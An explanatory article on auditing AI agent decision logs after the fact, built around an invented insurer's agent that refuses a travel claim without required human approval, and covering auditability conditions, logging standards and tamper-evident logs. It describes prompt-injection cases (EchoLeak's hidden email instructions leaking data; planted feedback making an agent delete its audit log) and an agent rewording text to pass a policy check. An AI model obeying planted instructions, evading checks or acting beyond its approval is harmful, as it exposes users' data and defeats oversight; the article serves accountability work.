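# Auditing AI decision logs after the fact: keeping, investigating and sharing the record

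## Why AI decisions are examined after the event

A decision log is a record of what an AI system received, did and produced, with the time and the software versions in use. Engineers keep these logs mainly to find faults, but the logs are also useful when somebody disputes what the system did. By then the company may have replaced the software, and the log may be the best evidence left. A post-hoc audit examines that evidence after the event to establish what the system did, whether that broke a rule, and who or what was responsible.

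Much of the current interest is in AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, often in many steps without a person approving each one. An agent built on a language model works by writing text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to query a database or send an email. Before it answers or acts, the model may also write text for itself, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. A transcript is the part of the log that records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs of one run in order.

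### A refused travel claim

In an invented case, a woman insures a holiday, falls ill three days before departure, cancels, and claims the cost of her flight and hotel through the insurer's website. She attaches a letter from her doctor. At 2.40 on a Sunday morning, the insurer's AI agent opens the claim, looks up her policy, enters a refusal in the claims system and emails her. The email's one-sentence explanation is that the policy excludes medical conditions that existed before she bought it. As far as she knows, she has no such condition, so she complains.

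The insurer bought access to the model behind its agent from another company, the developer. The insurer is the deployer. It wrote the agent's instructions, connected the agent to its databases and chose which decisions the agent could take alone. The claimant is the affected person. She filled in a web form and may not know that an AI system handled it. If the case has an end user, meaning a person who operates the system, it is the claims handler who supervises the agent's queue and was asleep at the time. The insurance regulator is an outside investigator with no stake in the dispute.

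These parties start with unequal evidence. The developer knows the most about the model and may hold its reasoning trace. The insurer has the policy, the claims database and the email. The claimant has the email and her own copy of the doctor's letter. The regulator has no evidence until it requests some.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar story. A company's agent looks through customer records, calls an outside service, then writes an email and sends it in an employee's name. A day later the recipient complains that the email revealed information the company should have kept private. Someone now has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper judges that most agent systems in use do not allow a confident answer. It distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability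 is the goal, an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Auditability is the property a system has when it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for that, and the paper breaks it down into five conditions. Auditing is the work of using that evidence to determine compliance and assign responsibility.

Logging and explaining also differ from auditing. Logging happens while the system runs, and nobody has to understand the entries at the time. An explanation gives a person the reasons for a decision. In the travel claim, a log entry might record that the agent opened the doctor's letter at 2.41, while an explanation would tell the claimant why the letter led to a refusal. An audit would compare the entry with the insurer's own rules and with the policy, and could find the refusal improper even if nobody had explained it. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson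 (2025) include this independence in their definition, under which a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". They still think explanations can help an auditor, and they list the opacity of large models among the main technical barriers to auditing.

### Why nobody can explain the decision at the time

AI decisions are often examined afterwards because nobody was present when they were made. When an insurer's AI agent refused a woman's claim one night, it took a minute or two, and she was the first person to read the refusal. The insurer could have required a handler to approve every refusal, but it would have lost much of the speed it bought the agent for.

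A harder problem is that a stated reason may not be faithful, meaning that it may not name the considerations that produced the decision. A language model can nearly always write a justification on request, and it will usually read well, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the refusal. That computation uses billions of numerical parameters, which do not correspond to the reasons people give. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls this mismatch between machine and human reasoning "intrinsic opacity" and lists it among several kinds of obstacle to understanding an automated decision. Researchers can test a stated reason, for instance by running the model many times with one detail of the transcript changed, but such tests require expertise and a preserved transcript, and the claimant has neither.

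Sometimes a reason, or at least a reasoning trace, exists but a company withholds it. The developer may give the insurer only the model's final answer, or a summary of the trace, because the full text could help a competitor. Cobbe and colleagues call concealment for commercial reasons "intentional opacity". They cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not get information on how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. They also note that obstacles can combine, as when a company hides a model that outsiders could not have understood anyway.

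They add an obstacle of their own, "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who design and run a system do not think to record facts about the organisation around it. Suppose a manager at the insurer had told the team in a meeting to make the agent stricter about medical claims, and nobody wrote it down. The transcript of the Sunday run would include the stricter instruction, but not who wanted it or why. Unless the company records such requests at the time, which takes little effort, it can later rely only on people's memories.

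### From flight recorders to the "ethical black box"

Aviation dealt with a version of this problem long ago, because the people who could best explain a crash often die in it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a short history of data recorders. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. Early ones stored the time, navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control movements. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings and the state of components. Road vehicles followed with event data recorders. The engineering body IEEE first published a standard for these in 2004, and the European Union has required them in new car models since July 2022.

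In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a vehicle's black box. They argued that a continuous record of sensor readings and relevant internal states would be critical to discovering "why and how a robot caused an accident", and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. Winfield later described the proposal as covering "all robots (and AIs)", in Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021). The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a general collection of engineering practices, includes the idea and adds that designers have to settle which ethical measures matter before they can decide what data to collect.

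The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 describes a black box that securely stores dated and timed operational data from a social robot, meaning one built to interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The recorder should capture the robot's decisions "ideally with the reasons for those decisions". However, the field for a decision and its reason is optional, like almost every other field of operational data, so a robot could meet the standard without recording any reasons.

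*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) examines how far such a recorder would get an investigator. According to the paper, accident investigators ask what happened, why, and what must change to prevent it happening again. The paper then works through a fictional case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot wanders about the flat instead of calling for help. The robot's black box has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub on and off for 24 hours, that its sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators can explain the sensor damage only after interviewing a cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week because the retirement complex told her to. They need the recorder, the interviews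 and an inspection of the flat to conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm. The paper observes that without the recorder and an established way of investigating, Rose's family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

The analogy with aircraft has important limits for language models. A flight recorder stores quantities whose meaning engineers know in advance, such as airspeed or the position of a switch. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) described a similar recorder for robots. It said that if the recorder stored the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The robot has an "ethical governor", a separate component responsible for its ethical choices, and the expectation is reasonable if engineers wrote that component as explicit rules. A language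 model has no such component. If an insurer stored every number the model computed while handling the travel claim, an investigator would have a complete record but no readable reason for the decision.

Air accident investigation also has a different purpose, which is to improve safety. Winfield and colleagues stress that it is normally kept separate from any attempt to assign blame or liability, so that people will speak openly. The claimant wants her claim paid, and the insurer and the developer hold evidence she needs. A finding that the agent misread her letter would cost the insurer money and might embarrass the developer. Airlines also have reasons to be defensive, but air accident investigators do not have to decide who pays.

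### Reviewing the process instead of the model

A recorder inside the machine also misses the decisions people made about the machine and its use. To cover these, Cobbe and colleagues proposed "reviewability", which requires an organisation to keep suitable technical and organisational records at every stage of a process, so that others can assess a single decision or the whole process. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the insurer, commissioning records would include its reasons for buying the agent and its assessment of the risks, while the transcript of the Sunday run belongs to decision-making. They ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will receive them, because indiscriminate logs threaten privacy and too much material can hide the important part as effectively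 as having no record.

The model for this is English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. These courts have long dealt with decision-makers whose minds they cannot inspect and who have no general duty to give reasons. With a few exceptions, the court judges the process rather than the outcome. It asks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, and whether the official handed the whole decision to somebody else. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this approach because an organisation can record the answers to most of these questions, but they do not want to impose the public-law standards themselves on private firms such as insurers.

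### What happened and why

The main objection to relying on logs is that they show what happened but not why. For example, on 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. According to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025), the flight recorders showed that both fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after take-off. On the cockpit voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The recordings did not establish why the switches had moved, so investigators had to examine the hardware. In July 2026 a minister told the Indian parliament that they had so far found no defects in the switches' locking mechanism, as Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reported. Seventeen months after the crash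 the inquiry was still in its "final stage", according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026), and the captain's father was asking the Supreme Court for an independent investigation.

The objection is valid but limited. Investigators started with a burnt-out aircraft, and within a month they had used the same recorders to narrow their inquiry to one question, how two switches came to move.

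Many disputes over AI decisions are easier to resolve because they depend on facts that a log can settle. The log might show that the letter from the claimant's doctor failed to load, that the database returned another customer's medical history, or that the agent applied this year's policy wording to a policy she bought last year. It might also show that no handler approved the refusal, although the insurer's rules required approval for any refusal on medical grounds. In any of these cases the insurer has to look at the claim again, whatever the model's reasons were. This works only if the log contains the relevant entry. If the insurer never recorded approvals, an auditor who finds none cannot tell whether the handler skipped the step or the system failed to note it. Nian and colleagues give such cases a separate verdict, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation.

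Now suppose the log shows that the agent opened the right letter and the right policy, and treated the doctor's mention of an old back injury as a pre-existing condition. The claimant may not need the model's reasons, since a human handler can read both documents and decide whether the refusal was correct. But she does need them if her complaint is about the reasons themselves. If she suspects that the agent is harsher on people with foreign-sounding names, a correct-looking transcript of her one claim will neither confirm that nor rule it out. Cobbe and colleagues note that administrative law is generally not concerned with outcomes, but that discrimination is one of the exceptions. They also warn that a machine-learning model can rely on proxies, which are data that stand in for a factor it should not use. To test the claimant's suspicion, an investigator would have to compare her claim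 with many others or experiment on the model.

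## Deciding what to record

A company has to decide what its AI agent will log before anyone knows which decision a customer will dispute. Omissions are usually permanent. An investigator can sometimes infer a missing fact from surviving material, but Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can restore a detail that the system never captured and that left no trace elsewhere. Their five conditions for auditability therefore work well as a checklist for designing the log.

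### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues start from the kind of finding an auditor wants to be able to make. It covers what the action was, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, and who was responsible, with some assurance that the underlying record is genuine. Each of these five elements depends on different evidence, so Nian and colleagues arrive at five conditions.

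The condition they call action recoverability concerns the actions that matter under the rules, such as database queries, file operations, approvals and emails. They measure what share of these actions the log records and how much of the necessary detail it keeps for each. The two measures can differ widely. If the insurer's log records "policy lookup" for every query but omits the query itself and the result, an auditor can't reconstruct any of the lookups, even though all of them are logged. For the refused travel claim, the auditor would know that the agent looked up a policy, but not whose policy it was.

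Lifecycle coverage extends this to the whole run, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether it passed the check the first time or the agent reworded it to get past the check. The paper measures both how many phases of a run the log covers and how much material is missing, because a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand. Neither number shows whether a missing phase never happened or happened but wasn't recorded. Software could mark the start and end of every phase, but the paper treats this as an open problem.

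Policy checkability means the log contains enough to decide mechanically whether a run complied with a rule. Responsibility attribution requires the log to connect each action to everyone and everything behind it. In the travel claim, the claims system changed the status to "refused" at the agent's request. The agent ran on the developer's model and was following instructions that somebody at the insurer wrote. The logging software that Nian and colleagues examined recorded what directly carried out an action but only part of the chain behind it. The remaining condition, evidence integrity, means nobody can alter the record unnoticed. An auditor who doubts this cannot rely on anything else in the log.

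A log can satisfy any four of these conditions and fail the fifth. The company has to decide how well a log must meet each one, and the paper gives no guidance on setting these thresholds. The paper also acknowledges that its work does not yet include measuring all five on one working system and carrying an audit through to a verdict.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

The paper's formal analysis covers "structural" rules, which software can check without judgement. For example, a rule might let an agent use a certain tool only after a user approves. The log can show that a run followed such a rule or broke it, or it can leave the question undecidable.

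Call the rule $\pi$, and let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that an auditor needs to decide it. Let $S_\pi$ be the steps of the run that could supply evidence, and $\hat{F}(s)$ the fields that the log preserves about step $s$. The auditor can decide the rule only if

$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat{F}(s),$$

which means that every necessary field has to survive somewhere among those steps. If one field is absent from all of them, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it does follow directly from their definition of a decidable rule. Its practical consequences are large all the same.

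Suppose the insurer has a rule that the agent must judge each claim under the policy wording in force when the customer bought her policy. To check this, an auditor needs the date of purchase and the edition of the wording that the agent read. The log has the date. For each lookup of the wording, it also has the time, the policy number and the word "success", but not the edition. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent applied the right wording to the travel claim, or to any other claim it has handled. Logging every login, every draft email and the duration of every query would not help. If the insurer added the edition number to each lookup entry, an auditor could check the rule for claims handled from then on, but not for earlier ones.

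The auditor could still identify the edition by reading the full text that the agent sent to the model, if the insurer happened to keep it. That text would count in the formula, which pools the fields from all relevant steps. This is a good reason to keep full inputs even when a log has carefully chosen fields.

The definition is too strict for some rules with several parts. Suppose a handler with medical training has to approve every medical refusal, but the log has no field for training. If the log reliably shows that nobody approved a refusal, the agent broke the rule. Under a literal reading of the proposition, though, the case would be undecidable because the training field is missing. The practical advice to write down the rules first and then list the fields each rule needs still holds.

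Many important questions in a dispute, such as whether an old back injury counts as a "pre-existing condition", depend on interpretation. No field in the log can settle them, so the log can only preserve the documents for a person to read.

### From a single score to a whole run

Simpler automated decisions need a much shorter record. Suppose the insurer also has a scoring model that rates each claim from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud and sends any claim above 0.80 to an investigator. The log entry for a claim that scored 0.83 might need only the input values, the model version, the score and the threshold. An auditor can load the same version, enter the same inputs and see whether the score is again 0.83. The inputs have to be the exact values the model received, because the customer database may have changed since. With this entry, the auditor could check how the decision was made, but not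 whether the model is fair.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. They note that an incident involving a conventional AI system may rest on a single input and output, while an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory. The insurer's agent chooses which documents to open as it runs, and each result becomes part of the input to the next step. Some of that input may no longer exist by the next morning, for instance if another program overwrites a database record. The researchers therefore want the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model, kept in storage that nobody can tamper with.

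Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reach a more detailed list by asking what could have caused an incident and what evidence would test each possibility. The cause may be a flaw in the system's design, such as a badly written instruction, or something in its circumstances, such as an ambiguous request or an unavailable database. They also look for what they call cognitive errors, visible faults in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out, though they do not assume that the agent thinks like a person. The travel agent would have failed at observation if it skipped the second page of the doctor's letter, and at understanding if it read the page but mistook a healed injury for a current illness.

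The information they ask developers and deployers to keep falls under three headings:

- **Activity logs.** These contain the standing instructions, the user's requests, any outside material such as web pages, the reasoning traces, and the model's responses and actions. Each component of the agent needs its own record, including the filters and the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Times and identifiers tie the records together.
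- **System versions and settings.** An investigator needs the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Change logs show whether a recent update introduced the fault. Serious cases may call for access to the system itself, so that investigators can run the incident again.
- **Tool details.** The record should identify each tool and its version, how the agent gained access to it, what the agent tried to do with it, what came back and what errors occurred. It should also describe the tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

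Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should keep from what it should put in an incident report. Prompts and tool results can contain personal data, so a report might include a redacted version while the company keeps the full log in case investigators ask for it.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows why investigators need detailed records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault, but the public notices do not explain why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have wrongly treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may have classified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Each explanation calls for a different repair. To determine which is correct, an investigator would need the email as the assistant received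 it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

Pustozerova and colleagues add items that matter when someone may have attacked the agent. They want a record of everything the agent read from or wrote to its long-term memory, since an attacker could plant a false instruction there weeks before it has any effect. They also want the log to show whose identity the agent used for each tool call and who delegated the task. At the insurer, the agent might use its own account or the permissions of the handler on duty. If the log shows only the handler's name, it will look as if she refused the claim herself.

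### One entry from the refused claim

The table below shows an invented log entry for the tool call that refused the travel claim. A full log would have a similar entry for every other step, from opening the claim to sending the email.

| Field | Value | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 58213, step 9 of 11, follows step 8 | Puts the steps in order and reveals gaps |
| Time | Sunday 14 June 2026, 02:41:37, UTC+1 | Allows comparison with other systems' records |
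| Identity | Account "claims-agent", no human user | Shows whose permissions the agent used |
| Origin of task | Web claim form, automatic assignment | Traces the action back to its start |
| Model | Developer's exact version identifier, temperature 0.2 | Makes a later rerun possible |
| Agent software | Instructions version 14, claims tool version 3.2 | Connects the decision to changes at the insurer |
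| Model input | Reference to the stored full text | Shows what the model had in front of it |
| Documents | Doctor's letter, two pages, both loaded; policy wording, 2025 edition | Shows whether the agent had the right evidence |
| Tool call | Set claim status to "refused", ground "pre-existing condition" | States the action and the ground for it |
| Result | Success; status before "open", after "refused" | Confirms that the action took effect |
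| Approval | None; the agent sent no request | Allows a check against the approval rule |
| Reasoning trace | Summary only; developer's request number | Tells an investigator where to ask for the rest |
| Integrity check | Code computed from this entry and the one before | Helps to expose later changes |

The approval field is never left blank, because a blank would be ambiguous. This entry lists the approval as "none", so an auditor can check it against the insurer's rules. If those rules required a handler's approval for medical refusals, the agent broke them.

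The log also has to describe tool calls in terms a person can interpret. If an agent operates software by moving a pointer around the screen, a raw log might record a click at certain coordinates. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend translating such low-level events into meaningful ones, such as a click on the "approve" button, but they consider doing this reliably an open research problem.

The insurer cannot fill in every field alone. It knows the version of its own instructions, but it knows the exact model version only if the developer supplies one, and the developer may withhold the full reasoning trace. The insurer should settle both points in the contract before it deploys the agent.

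### What it costs

Storing everything on these lists costs less than their length suggests. Suppose the insurer's systems make one million decisions a day, and each entry takes 20 kilobytes (KB), enough for about 3,000 words of plain text. The log then grows by 20 gigabytes a day, or about 3.65 terabytes (TB) in six months, which fits on a single hard disk.

Full agent transcripts take more storage, and how much depends on how the software stores them. Agent software commonly resends the whole transcript to the model at every step. If a run has ten model calls and each adds 20 KB, a log that saves every input in full will hold 20 + 40 + … + 200 = 1,100 KB for one decision. At a million decisions a day, that is about 200 TB in six months. A log that saves each piece of text once and refers back to it needs 200 KB per decision, or 36.5 TB over the same period. Scanned letters would add to both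 totals, but the same method works for them.

Logging also slows the agent down slightly. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a tool that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules and writes a signed record before the call goes ahead. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The same group built the tool, so an independent test would be useful, but the delay is small enough that speed is a weak reason for keeping poor records. Privacy is a better reason to record less, since a complete log of travel claims would contain many medical letters.

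### Logging standards are still in draft

A common standard would save companies from designing all this from scratch, but the law does not provide one. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the logging articles of the EU's AI Act prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

The main effort among engineers to standardize records is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a single call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends, for example, that a span's name combine the type of operation with the name of the model. Such conventions would let an investigator search the insurer's records and another company's with the same query.

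The conventions keep changing, however. Greptime (2026), a database company that has tracked the versions, lists five releases with changes for generative AI, from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the company that supplies the model, and 1.38 added details of tool calls. In June 2026 the project moved this work into a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August and was still labelled "Development", according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing software keeps the names from version 1.36 or earlier unless somebody switches it over. Two programs at the same insurer could therefore record the same fact under different names, and an auditor who searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other. The insurer should log the version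 of the conventions along with the data.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a more formal standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage that spring and that a companion European draft, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still lists the international text as a final draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition.

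Even a finished standard will leave much of the choice of what to record to the company. The German engineering association VDE says the European draft requires companies to identify the appropriate events to log through risk management. An insurer that doesn't consider outdated policy wording a risk could follow that process and still leave the wording's edition number out of its logs.

### How gaps arise in practice

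A sound plan can also fail because of a single setting. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed such a failure in a report on the risks of its systems. The company uses classifiers, programs that examine exchanges with a model and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not cover the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the roughly 50,000 people with access generated about 133 million exchanges.

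The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so none of them reached a reviewer. A company may have good reasons to disable a filter, such as letting its own staff test a model, but unfiltered exchanges are the ones that most need a record. Anyone watching the review queue would have seen no entries from these platforms, just as if there had been no problems.

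Anthropic could investigate later because the raw transcripts had survived. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message that a person had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but staff read no transcripts that the model had passed as harmless, so their review could not show how much misuse the model had missed.

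Anthropic now plans to record far more of its own AI development. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's goal of keeping the logs of every critical activity in one place and having AI search them for problems. Somebody will still have to decide which activities are critical. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, as The Next Web notes.

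The insurer could reduce the risk of a similar gap by using separate switches for logging and filters and recording every change to either. It could also send a test claim through the agent each day and check that the expected log entries appear. It would need a test for each route by which claims reach the agent, because a single test through the public website would not expose a fault like Anthropic's, which affected only certain platforms.

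## Making the record hard to alter

When the claimant disputes the refusal of her claim, the insurer is a party to the dispute and also keeps most of the evidence. Suppose the insurer's rules required a handler to approve every medical refusal, but the log shows that nobody approved this one. An employee with access to the log could change the approval field from "none" to "approved by duty handler", and the regulator would later receive a record that looks complete and supports the insurer.

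Even an honest insurer cannot prove that it left the log alone. Threats to the log can also come from beyond the insurer's staff. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize customer feedback that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends the database a command that deletes its audit log.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that the logger cannot be trusted. Auditors therefore challenge it to prove that particular entries are still present and that the log is consistent with what they saw earlier. An insider can still alter a tamper-evident log, but an auditor can detect the change. This protection covers only entries made before the insider took control, because the insider can write anything in the log after that.

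### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest safeguard is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones and their deletion. It prevents accidents and casual tampering, but an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off, or copy the log to a new disk with one entry changed and present the copy as the original. Crosby and Wallach made a similar objection to the "write-only" appliances then on sale, whose security depended on the appliance working correctly.

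With a hash chain, an auditor can check the log without trusting the storage. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short code. The common function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

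$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the content of entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses essentially this formula.

If the employee changes the approval field in step 9 of the travel claim, an auditor who recomputes that step's hash will find that it doesn't match the stored one. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, step 10 will no longer match, because the insurer's software computed step 10's hash from the old hash of step 9. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every hash from step 9 to the end of the log.

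Someone who alters a hash-chained log can recompute its hashes so that the chain is valid again. This takes an ordinary computer about a minute for a day's log of 20 gigabytes.

He could also cut entries off the end. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed hash chain. The check caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments. It did not catch deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that auditors can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but replaying it reveals truncation only if the auditor already knows the last hash or the number of entries.

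### Signatures

A digital signature makes an entry harder to rewrite for anyone who lacks the signer's private key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If the insurer's software signs every entry, a hacker who reaches the database but not the private key cannot produce a convincing replacement. The insurer also cannot easily disown an entry it signed.

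Aegis, the tool-call checker mentioned earlier, combines signatures with a hash chain and gives each agent its own key. In a test on a local installation, Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls delayed by at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by at most 23.1. The delay covers the whole checking step, including the trip to a checking service and a scan for signs of attack. The cryptography probably accounts for little of it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, and verifying signatures took most of that time.

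Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of logs from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 is append-only, level 2 adds a hash chain and level 3 adds signatures. They found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Aegis reaches level 3, but even that does not protect the claimant from the insurer, which holds the private key and can change an entry, rebuild the chain and sign everything again. Aegis is designed on the assumption that its own software can be trusted and the language model cannot. That is sensible for stopping a manipulated agent, but it does not protect against a dishonest company.

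If an agent can read its own signing key, an attacker could manipulate the agent into signing false entries, so *aiAuthZ* keeps the keys away from the software that runs the agent. Some other schemes periodically replace the key and destroy the old one. An intruder then cannot re-sign entries signed with the old keys, but a company that intended to cheat could keep copies of them.

### Depositing the latest hash elsewhere

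The insurer can guard against its own tampering by storing the latest hash somewhere it cannot alter. Suppose it sends the hash and the number of entries to an independent timestamping service every hour. The agent refused the travel claim at 2.41, so the 3.00 deposit covers the refusal. When the complaint arrives on Monday, the insurer can still rewrite its log, but the new chain will not produce the hash deposited on Sunday. If it cuts off the end of the log, the number of entries will not match the deposited number. Each deposit is only a few dozen bytes and does not disclose the claims.

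A regulator, a commercial service or a public log can hold the deposit. *aiAuthZ* suggests a transparency log (a public append-only list) or a storage area locked against changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain, which is hard for any one party to rewrite because there are many independent copies. A locked storage area in the insurer's own account provides weaker evidence, because the insurer chose the lock and may be able to remove it.

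An hourly deposit leaves up to an hour in which the insurer can alter new entries unnoticed. This risk is small for the travel claim, since nobody had complained by 3.00 on Sunday morning, but it would be larger if the insurer knew at once that something had gone wrong. If the log no longer matches a deposited hash, the regulator knows that somebody changed it but needs a backup to recover the original text. The insurer also has to start making deposits before any complaint, because a first deposit made afterwards can only show that the log has not changed since that deposit.

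A dishonest insurer could also keep two logs, one showing that a handler approved the refusal and another showing that nobody did. The insurer deposits the hash of one log with the regulator and gives the other log to the claimant's lawyer. Both logs pass every check, and the fraud is discovered only if the regulator and the lawyer compare hashes. If the insurer has to publish each hash in one place that everyone can read, the regulator and the lawyer can compare them without knowing about each other.

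The insurer can delete medical letters and still keep a permanent chain. The *aiAuthZ* design stores the sensitive text separately, encrypted, and puts only a hash of it in the chain. The operator can erase the text and record the erasure as a new entry, and the chain still passes the check.

### Proving that one entry belongs

A chain is awkward for checking a single entry. If the insurer deposits one hash at the end of each day, the claimant's expert would need every later entry from Sunday to confirm that the refusal at 2.41 a.m. belongs to that day's chain. If the insurer logs a million decisions a day, evenly spread, at 20 kilobytes each, that is nearly 18 gigabytes of other customers' records.

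A Merkle tree avoids this. The insurer hashes each entry separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root, which depends on every entry. A log of 1,048,576 entries, or $2^{20}$, takes 20 rounds of pairing.

To prove that the claimant's entry is in the log, the insurer gives her expert the entry and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root, one from each round. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. The expert hashes the entry, joins the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash in order. If the final result equals the published root, the entry was in the log when the insurer published it. The proof needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes for $n$ entries, so doubling the length of the log adds only one hash.

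Crosby and Wallach built a version called a history tree, which also lets the logger prove that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, again without handing over the entries. Their implementation recorded more than 1,750 events a second and answered more than 8,000 audit requests a second. The insurer would need to record about 130 events a second for a million runs a day with 11 steps each, so the implementation was already fast enough in 2009. Crosby and Wallach stressed the importance of auditing, because these proofs reveal tampering only if somebody requests them.

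One of the 20 hashes belongs to another customer's entry. If that entry were short and predictable, the claimant could guess its contents, hash the guess and see whether it matched. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

### Recording who approved what

The chains described so far protect entries about the agent's actions. Ojewale and colleagues apply the same method to the decisions people make about a model. Their design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs report technical events, such as the start of a training run or a change in a model's settings. People enter approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements through a separate command-line tool. The storage layer writes both kinds of entry to one hash-chained file. The use layer lets an auditor check the chain, filter it by model or date, and export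 part of it.

For the travel claim, such a trail could show who approved version 14 of the agent's instructions, when, and on what conditions. That would help if somebody had made the agent stricter on medical claims. Ojewale and colleagues have released a small working version in Python. Each entry contains its own hash and the previous entry's hash, except the first, which uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. The checking function reports how many entries it examined and where it found the first mismatch. The wider design allows for signatures and outside deposits.

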